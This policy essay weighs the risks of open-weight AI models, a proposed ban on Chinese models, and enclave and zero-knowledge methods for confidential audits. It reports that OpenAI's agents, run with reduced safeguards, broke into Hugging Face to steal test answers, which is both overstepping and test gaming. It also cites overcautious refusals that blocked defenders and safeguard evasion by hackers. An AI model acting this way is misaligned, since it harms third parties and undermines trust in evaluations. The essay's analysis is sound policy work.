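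The security team wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but the analysis required sending them real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did in hours what it said would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the credentials mentioned in the logs inside the company.

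Hugging Face published this account on 16 July without knowing which model the attacker had used. Five days later, OpenAI identified the agents as its own, as Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability with their safeguards reduced, and the models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Limits on public access could not have prevented this attack, because the developer was running its own models.

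Willison argues that limits meant to protect people may be making them less safe, and adds that Claude Fable 5 would not proofread the article about the breach. If the safeguards blocked a request that harmless, they were probably hindering many defenders besides Hugging Face.

### Would verified access have been enough?

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, and said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The company's business depends on open models, so it had a strong incentive to draw a broader conclusion.

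OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, offers another reading in *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. It argues that the provider had no way to check who was asking. If Hugging Face could have proved that the logs came from its own systems and that an authorised team was investigating, the provider could have made a narrow exception. OpenMined is promoting its own technology for proving such things, which it is still testing, but its argument doesn't depend on that product, because a provider could also check a security team's identity in advance by ordinary means.

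OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Hugging Face did not say in its disclosure whether it had registered with anyone. A well-run registration scheme would probably have solved Hugging Face's immediate problem.

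Verified access would still have left Hugging Face dependent on an outside company. It would have had to send that company stolen credentials during the breach, and the company might have been OpenAI, whose agents were responsible. A provider can also change its rules or lose the right to offer a model, as Anthropic did in June. A small firm that has never thought about registering is unlikely to have approval when it needs it, although it is also unlikely to have the hardware to run GLM-5.2.

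So the breach is good evidence that defenders need a capable model they control. It is weaker evidence that the most capable models should be open, because GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models and was still good enough for Hugging Face's response. A rule strict enough to keep GLM-5.2 off the market would have affected that response, but a rule that held back only more dangerous models would not have.

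### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

A few weeks before the breach, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around the safeguards on the same model, GLM-5.2. It also reported that the security company Graphistry was recommending the model for defensive work.

The companies that signed the July letter argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Dario Amodei, in Anthropic's reply, took this to mean that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Papadatos, of the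 non-profit SaferAI, calls that overstated, pointing out in the same article that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

In cybersecurity, the effect of access limits depends heavily on how quickly people install fixes, and Mozilla's work on Firefox provides evidence for both sides. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026 after gaining access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That is an impressive result for defenders, but Anthropic was restricting access to the model at the time, so it supports giving defenders a head start more than giving everyone the model at once. This is awkward for Mozilla, which signed the July letter. Mozilla may also have put more people on the work that month, so the model may not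 account for the whole increase.

Mozilla publishes some security fixes before the updated browser reaches users, so attackers can study a fix and find the flaw while users are still exposed. In a controlled test reported in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases and built a working attack on each for about $1,000. Mozilla could shorten the delay, which would help regardless of who has the model, but hospitals and factories that run old software have a harder problem.

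Events outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a run of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. Lambert also thought that reports of overstretched security responders looked like a sign that the system was working. A rise in disclosures can mean that defenders are finding more flaws, so it doesn't show whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

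Better evidence would come from comparing how soon attackers exploit a newly fixed flaw with how soon most users install the fix, before and after a major open release. Investigators would also need to record which models attackers used. This can be hard. In the Hugging Face case, the victim had the full log and still could not identify the model.

In biology, Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example of a best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. Vaccines can't be distributed overnight the way software companies can send a fix to millions of machines.

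This argument is plausible, though the published evidence for it is thin. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The report also describes measures that could narrow that advantage, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling medicines, but says there is little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against AI-related threats.

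Useful experiments would measure whether people with a model get further in real laboratory work than people without one, and at which step they fail. Researchers would also need to know how much AI shortens the development, manufacture and distribution of a treatment. Faster development helps little if manufacture and distribution still take a year. Until someone has measured this, evidence that open models help defenders of computer networks shouldn't count for much in biology. Likewise, Amodei's fears about viruses are a weak reason to restrict a model that is good only at hacking.

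### Marginal risk

A model that can help attackers may add little to what they can already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues used marginal risk, the risk that a release adds, as their central test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step test for marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what already exists. An analyst identifies the threat, assesses how serious it would be without open models, and examines existing defences. The analyst then gathers evidence of what open models add, assesses how easily people could defend against that addition, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk. This does not mean that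 the risk was small, and the models they were writing about were far weaker than today's.

Their framework is useful for judging demonstrations. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, asked a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. This identifies a threat, which is the first step, but doesn't establish whether the answer was correct or gave Yoon more than he could find in a textbook. The Firefox test is more informative because it produced working attacks at a known price. Someone would still have to compare that price with the cost of hiring a skilled hacker or getting the same work out of a closed model to measure the marginal risk.

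A new open model may add almost no risk compared with other open models, but a great deal compared with closed models that refuse harmful requests and whose developers watch for misuse. Developers who cite marginal risk should therefore say which comparison they mean.

Bengio and colleagues raise the different problem that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even when each release looks acceptable. Suppose regulators allow any model that raises the existing risk by no more than 5 per cent. After ten such releases, the risk could be 63 per cent higher without any developer breaking the rule. OpenAI's researchers conceded much the same point about gpt-oss.

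Marginal risk is still a useful measure despite this reply. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, blocking one more model that has it achieves little and deprives legitimate users of the model. But a regulator also needs a fixed upper limit, above which a release counts as dangerous regardless of what is already public. Otherwise each careless release, even one by a developer in another country, makes the next one easier to justify.

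### Kimi K3 and the debate over a ban

The Chinese company Moonshot opened its Kimi K3 model to users on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building what users see on a website), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It also finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking while costing 40 per cent less.

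Its hacking ability was less impressive. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers set it a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It did complete the whole attack once in ten attempts, but nobody was defending the network. In another test, based on 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so in about half the cases.

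US officials accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) calls the allegation technically weak, citing Lambert's view that Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence. Officials nevertheless floated ways to restrict Chinese models, including declaring a national emergency to limit commercial transactions, banning government use, and having intelligence agencies and financial regulators send warning letters. By September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

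Amodei and the signatories of the July letter agreed on this argument. Amodei wrote that a ban on American businesses using Chinese weights would not stop attackers, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that the White House adviser David Sacks was among those accusing Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, but the ban Amodei opposed would have protected companies such as Anthropic from competition.

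A ban could have disrupted many businesses. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights in August 2026, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. These figures cover only traffic through OpenRouter, whose customers probably care more about price than most.

### How far behind are open models?

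The same argument about reach applies to American rules on American developers. If a foreign open model can already do what a restricted domestic model can, the restriction mostly hurts the domestic developer. How often this happens depends on the gap between open and closed models, which researchers measure in different ways.

For general ability, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and compares when open and closed models reached similar scores. Digital Watch reported that the US government's CAISI found a longer gap using its own measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days open models took to reach closed models' earlier scores.

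Researchers measure hacking ability on its own. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), used 70 short tasks and simulated networks. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a separate cyber index. The newest result, from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), comes from three new simulated networks with stronger defences.

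| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, via Digital Watch | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Leading open models, average from January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
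| Lee and Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Attacks on better-defended networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4–5 months |

The estimates range from three to eight months, partly because they cover different models and abilities. They could be too high, because AISI says it probably underestimated open models slightly by making no special effort to draw out their best performance. They could also be too low, because they compare released models, and companies keep stronger ones to themselves, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

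AISI treats the gap as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before anyone can run an equally capable model without safeguards. Restricting access to a closed model therefore gains a few months at most. Mozilla's April fixes suggest that this time can be useful, but only if defenders can use the model.

When open models catch up, they are often cheaper. AISI calculated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far in the attack, but at that price an attacker could afford dozens of attempts.

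Raschka's figures best support the argument from reach when it is applied to American open-weight developers. Amazon's Ergo was nearly three months further behind the closed frontier than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American rule that held Ergo back would have withheld a weaker model than one anyone could download from China. The argument would fail for an American open model more dangerous than anything already published, because delaying that model would also delay public access to its dangerous abilities. The argument is therefore much stronger against a rule covering every large open model than against one covering only models with abilities new to the public.

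### Could hosting sites and cloud companies enforce a ban?

MacCarthy thinks critics have given up on enforcement too easily. If a model fails a mandatory safety test, MacCarthy would ban it and apply the ban to services that distribute it, including hosting sites such as Hugging Face and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Governments already outlaw guns and child sexual abuse material without expecting perfect compliance, and MacCarthy argues that driving a dangerous model underground would deter ordinary companies and users.

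Bengio and colleagues partly support this. They say that removing a model from hosting sites is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but that motivated people can still obtain it if someone has stored a copy or posted it elsewhere. A ban enforced through hosts would therefore work best against the least capable attackers. That would help if the worry is that a model will turn amateurs into competent hackers, but it would help less against a criminal group or a foreign government.

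Restricting access through cloud companies is more promising for the largest models. Most users have to rent the hardware for a model the size of Kimi K3, and a cloud provider can refuse to rent it to them. But this control weakens with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less. If that trend continues, a cloud ban would delay widespread access to a given ability by about a year, and users could turn to cloud companies in other countries well before then.

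The comparison with child sexual abuse material is also weaker than it looks, because that material has no legitimate use and almost every government wants it gone. A strong open model has many legitimate users who would want to keep it, and Hugging Face might have been one. If GLM-5.2 had failed an American test, the company would have had to delete the model from its own site, even though it needed the model to investigate the attack. A law could exempt verified defenders, but someone would have to verify them, and commercial providers had failed to solve that problem.

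### Agreement with China

MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach facilities and companies abroad, and looks to cooperation with China to close that gap. The two governments already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres, and MacCarthy wants similar cooperation on narrow technical dangers, such as biological weapons. MacCarthy also suggests making compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling in the United States, which would give Chinese companies a reason to take part. This incentive applies to Moonshot's paid service but is weaker for its free weights, because Americans can download them even if Moonshot can't sell in the United States.

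Amodei also says mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require the Chinese Communist Party's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-enabled biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. Just Security would prefer a neutral international agency whose test results every government would accept. It points out that China already makes developers submit AI models for review before offering them to the Chinese public. That review concerns political content, so it shows Beijing is willing to screen models, but not that it would screen for the same dangers as Washington.

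China shows some signs of restraint. In August, Z.AI delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). OpenMined cites reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable systems. Such limits could shrink the supply of strong Chinese weights without any American ban, which would greatly weaken the argument from reach.

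But a voluntary delay is much weaker than an enforceable agreement. GLM-5.3 later built the six Firefox attacks, so two weeks of testing evidently did not remove the ability that had worried Z.AI. An agreement would have to specify what happens when a model fails, and both governments would have to accept those consequences for their own leading companies. Without an agreement, American rules can still reduce the danger from American models, but they can't limit what the public can download.

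### Does restriction push use out of sight?

Even a limit that binds everyone in one country may move the risk elsewhere. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models without providing a supervised alternative sends users to unofficial copies and to providers beyond Western regulation, where nobody can audit what they do. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, gives countries that cannot train their own models more attention than most participants in this debate do.

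The evidence for displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips past American export controls between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that people will evade controls on something valuable, but the case involves hardware. The controls may also have reduced the total number of chips China obtained, since we don't know from this case how many more it would have bought legally.

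The second piece of evidence is a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. But these employees were breaking a company rule by using easily accessible public AI services. A developer or regulator can still monitor a public service, so this hidden use differs from running an unapproved model on a private machine.

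Neither example compares the use of open models before and after a government restricted them, so neither establishes the claim. Gomes accepts that access limits and licensing can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and argues more narrowly that displacement may cancel the benefit if people have no supervised alternative. That is a reasonable hypothesis, and it suggests subsidising access to monitored cloud services, which would keep more users under supervision. Gomes, however, prefers controls built into the chips.

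The argument about dependence has firmer support. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered specialised AI chips. The United States and China together had 49 regions with these chips, and the rest of the world had 52. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. A country without this hardware can't train a frontier model, but it can download a smaller open one and adapt it to its own language or health service.

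The June 2026 order against Anthropic is more direct evidence than anything Gomes cites. Any government abroad that relied on Fable would have lost access to it overnight because of a decision in Washington.

How much a restriction on open weights would hurt these countries depends on which models it covers. Most of the benefits Gomes describes come from models small enough to run on ordinary servers, and a rule limited to the most dangerous frontier models would leave those available. The harm would grow if legislators lowered the rule's threshold, or if small models became capable enough to cross it. A country using open weights still relies on Moonshot, Alibaba or Meta to publish the next version, but no foreign official can take away the version it already has.

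## How an audit can keep both the model and the test secret

An audit before publication has to take place while the weights are still private. If the developer sends them to an auditor, a thief or a careless employee could leak them. If the auditor instead sends its test questions to the developer's servers, the developer could train its next model on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem, because each side needs something the other has good reason to withhold.

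The problem disappears once a developer publishes the weights, but remains for closed models and for open-weight models that haven't been released yet. In a confidential audit, the auditor tests such a model without obtaining the weights, and the developer never sees the test.

### What each side wants to hide

Besides the weights, developers guard the model's architecture, its training methods and data, and versions without safeguards, according to Bucknall and colleagues. An auditor running a worst-case test needs a version without safeguards, which is the one a developer has most reason to keep from thieves. A company that plans to publish its weights anyway would lose less money from an early leak, but the leak would defeat the purpose of testing before release.

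Evaluators worry mainly about contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data and inflate its scores. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. Some questions are also dangerous. For example, a test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon may contain information that a government wants to keep secret.

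A developer that knows how a test works can sometimes cheat on it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when outsiders are testing its model and controls the machines the model runs on.

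Evaluators usually test closed models through the developer's own service. Some developers promise certain customers not to keep any data, but an evaluator cannot verify this. OpenAI's o3 model therefore received only the "semi-private" questions from ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and not the fully private set.

A neutral organisation that both sides trusted could see everything and report the result. Bucknall and colleagues expect this to be politically difficult because developers would have to give up some control. They also warn that a badly drafted audit law could put the weights at risk. Evaluators have little bargaining power because developers can refuse to cooperate, but a legal duty to cooperate could reverse that imbalance.

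### Enclaves, hashes and attestation

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated and encrypted part of a computer that its operator cannot read. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

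When an enclave starts, the chip creates a key for that enclave alone and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. An employee of the cloud company who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

Encryption hides the data from the operator, but the auditor also needs to know what the program inside will do with it. So the machine computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up to the program that will run the test. The chip then signs the list of hashes, and this signed list is called the attestation.

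An auditor checks the attestation before sending any questions:

1. She sends the enclave a random number, which has to appear in the attestation. This prevents the operator from reusing an old one.
2. She checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.
3. She compares the hashes with those of the software she expects.
4. If everything matches, she sends her questions over an encrypted connection tied to a key that the enclave created when it started. Only the software she has just checked can read them.

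The third step works only if the auditor knows which program a hash belongs to. Ideally the source code is public and the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the code gets the same file with the same hash. She can compile it herself or rely on someone she trusts to do it. Nobody outside the chip manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers of firmware, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for those.

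An enclave protects the data from the operator, but not from the software running inside it. If that software allowed remote logins, an administrator could change it after the attestation. If it could send messages freely, it could copy the questions to the developer. Both parties therefore need to read and approve the code before they upload anything valuable.

The code that runs a model can reveal how the developer built it, and an evaluator may want to hide its scoring method, so Trask and colleagues propose letting each party black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, which includes ordinary arithmetic but nothing that can send data out. The check shows each party that the other's hidden code cannot leak secrets, without revealing what that code does.

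### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combined these parts into a procedure that follows a model from preparation to public use.

The optional preparation stage is for models too large for the enclave. The developer encrypts the model and uploads it to an enclave, which makes a smaller copy by storing each weight less precisely. The enclave then signs an attestation containing the hashes of both versions. Anyone who later sees the smaller model's hash can confirm which original it came from.

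The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and questions. The auditor uploads these, encrypted, to a fresh enclave, and the developer uploads the encrypted model. The test runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off area that stops the model or the test code from interfering with the rest of the enclave. The enclave then releases a single overall result and publishes an attestation in a public log that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions.

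The last stage lets users confirm that they are talking to the audited model. The company loads its public model into another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. A user sends an encrypted prompt and receives a reply with an attestation that links it to the model and its audit result. A company could not pass an audit with one model and secretly serve another through this system.

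A weakness of the preparation stage is that the attestation proves the small model came from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A more precise version of the same model scored 58.9 per cent on a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models, though that version could also take in more text at once. If an audit measures dangerous knowledge, compression could make the large model look safer than it is.

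The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the cost with that of three set-ups without an enclave.

| Set-up | Machine price per hour | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 |
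| No enclave, 8 CPU cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, GPU | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 |

Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as running it on the GPU, mostly because the enclave used CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. Running the model on four CPU cores without an enclave already cost about 22 times as much as the GPU. Adding the enclave multiplied the CPU price by 2.2, mostly because it needed a machine that cost twice as much to rent. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10 per cent.

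Speed would be a bigger obstacle than price. At the prototype's rates, a test of 10 million tokens would cost about $580, a small fraction of the audit fees that Brundage and colleagues estimate. But a single machine would take about two months to run it.

Enclaves on GPUs should largely solve this. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version using them to have an overhead as low as five times. Trask and colleagues put the overhead at under 5 per cent for Nvidia's H100 chip. That figure is probably optimistic for a whole audit, because it comes from Nvidia itself and an audit also involves encryption, file transfers and set-up.

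### The 2024 trial on GPT-2

OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) tried a GPU enclave in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, in which GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for Anthropic's private models and was tested on five rows of a biology dataset. The enclave combined an H100 GPU with an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud.

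Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds went to transferring the files, running the model and returning the result. People spent the rest of the time writing, reviewing and approving the code.

The model and the data were both public, so neither organisation risked exposing a secret. The outside researcher could also see GPT-2's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. The trial showed that two organisations could carry out the procedure, but it couldn't show whether a company would trust the procedure with a valuable model.

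### The 2026 trial on Gemini

Google took that step with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the smaller models in its 2025 range. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the trial on 27 August. OpenMined's PySyft software managed the exchange. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI ran one evaluation with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran another with its own prompts.

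The MLCommons prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered topics such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's prompts were meant to draw out content that would be harmful there.

Under the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, one party starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can turn the enclave off but has no other special control. Both parties check the attestation. They can exchange dummy versions of the model and the test, so that each can write code that will work with the other's. They then upload the real versions and review each other's code, with any agreed parts blacked out. The enclave runs the test only after both approve, and they choose beforehand who will receive the result. In the MLCommons evaluation, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them.

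Both sides had something to lose this time, unlike in 2024, so the test is much stronger evidence that companies will accept the method. Trask and colleagues give no scores, so it isn't evidence about Gemini's safety. The test also needed only one H100, and the team has not yet tried the method on much larger models that run across many GPUs. The paper on the 2024 trial had warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster might reveal proprietary details.

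Trask and colleagues acknowledge that they had hoped to run Gemini using only components from open-source libraries, but this proved too much work for the project. Some of Google's code therefore stayed private, and AVERI could not inspect all of it or check all of it against an approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it, but still had to trust that the uninspected code would not copy its prompts or treat them differently from ordinary requests. The method is meant to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

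Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the enclave's operating system. Google publishes the system's source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes a private signing key, so an outsider who compiles the same code gets a different hash. AVERI could confirm that the enclave was running the version Google had named, but couldn't independently confirm that this version matched the public code.

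The most awkward gap is that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave's user normally assumes that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer won't work together against them. In this trial, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, so AVERI needed to keep the prompts secret from it. In 2024, Microsoft and Nvidia verified the enclave, and neither owned the model.

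Nothing suggests that Google took advantage of these gaps, and its employees helped write the report that discloses them. Still, the company's announcement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" goes further than the technical report supports. Using another company's cloud, or letting the auditor choose who verifies the attestation, would fix much of the problem with little technical work.

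The slowest part was again the human work of legal agreements and code review, which would take less time if auditors and developers could reuse a standard procedure. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, has begun research that might help. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined in March to study evaluations in which the model, data or test must stay confidential. The results will inform voluntary standards, but the announcement doesn't commit CAISI to using the method in its own tests of frontier models.

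### Auditing a model that has to be retrained

Both trials tested a finished model by asking it questions. A worst-case test of an open-weight model also involves training it to be more dangerous, which takes much more memory than answering questions. A large model may not fit in an enclave at all.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around this limit. The method is for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model and want to know that the company did the work. The training runs at full speed on ordinary machines. The company divides the training record into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers over a few training steps. It saves the numbers at the edges of each block and gives the customer hashes of those numbers. Later the customer picks some blocks at random, and an enclave recalculates each one from its saved starting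 point to check whether it reaches the saved end point.

A dishonest company is more likely to be caught if it fakes more blocks. If it fakes 5 per cent of the blocks and the customer checks 50 blocks, the chance of missing every fake is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent, so the customer will probably catch it. If it fakes only one block in a thousand, a customer who checks 50 blocks has about a 5 per cent chance of catching it.

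An auditor could use this to confirm that a developer had carried out the hostile training the two had agreed on. OpenAI did such training when it tested gpt-oss, and outsiders had to rely on its account of the process. The check would expose a developer that skipped most of the work, but it would not show whether the agreed training was the best attack available.

### When enclave hardware fails

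Enclaves also help protect model weights from theft, so developers have a reason to adopt them even if no law requires an audit. Irregular, the security firm that tested GLM-5.2, notes that the research organisation RAND recommends this technology at the two highest of its five security levels for model weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* lists protecting weights as one of two main reasons to use it. If developers install enclaves to prevent theft, auditors may be able to use the same equipment.

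But researchers have broken enclaves several times, and Schnabl and colleagues cite different kinds of attack. In side-channel attacks, an attacker works out secrets from indirect signs of what the chip is doing. This breaks confidentiality, so a model or a test could leak. In other attacks, the operator interferes with the enclave while it runs. This breaks integrity, so the software may no longer do what both parties approved. Attacks on how a computer addresses its memory have also undermined attestation, so a compromised enclave could pass for a sound one.

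Manufacturers can often fix such flaws. The attestation includes the firmware's security version, so an auditor can refuse to use a machine that lacks the latest fix. A leak of the chip's secret numbers, or of the keys behind the manufacturer's certificates, would be worse. Trask and colleagues say this would undermine every other guarantee, because nobody could then tell a genuine attestation from a forged one.

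An auditor who learns that an enclave's integrity failed can repeat the test on a better machine, and an evaluator whose questions leaked can write new ones, at some expense. But nobody can recover leaked weights, so a developer of closed models has the most to lose if confidentiality fails.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. They acknowledge that this makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe. Suppose each of three enclaves has an independent 5 per cent chance of being broken. The chance that all three are broken, leaving no sound result, is about 1 in 8,000. The chance that at least one is broken and can leak the model is about 14 per cent.

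Secrets can also escape through the systems around an enclave. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an investigation in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone using them. OpenRouter then disconnected three companies that run models for others, apparently including one that works only with enclaves. This doesn't show that any enclave failed, since a service may handle prompts before they reach the protected machine, but it suggests that an auditor should check the whole route her questions take.

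### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test result

A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A developer could use one to prove its model's test score without showing anyone the weights or asking anyone to trust a chip.

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) sets out the steps. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. The developer then runs the model on the test questions, calculates the score, and produces a proof that the committed model got that score on those questions. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment.

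The developer's software turns every step of the calculation into equations and encodes the numbers in them as polynomials. The checker tests the polynomials at random points instead of repeating the calculation, which would require the weights. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if the degree is 100 and the checker picks from about 2^124 possible points, a false polynomial has less than a 1 in 10^35 chance of passing. Random masking stops the values at those points from revealing anything about the weights.

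The equations need exact whole numbers, but AI models normally use rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware. Developers therefore have to prove results for a whole-number version of the model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) found that one such version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. Solberg's whole-number versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The differences may therefore matter little for an overall score, but they matter more if an auditor wants to know exactly what the original model would have written.

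Generating these proofs used to be impractical for large models but has become much faster. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives figures for two earlier systems, zkLLM and zkPyTorch. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a system called FlashProve, and Solberg of MoonMath.ai published Sable.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One pass over 2,048 tokens | Under 15 minutes |
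| zkPyTorch | Llama 3, 8 billion | One token | 150 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | A window of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds, averaged over a batch |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |

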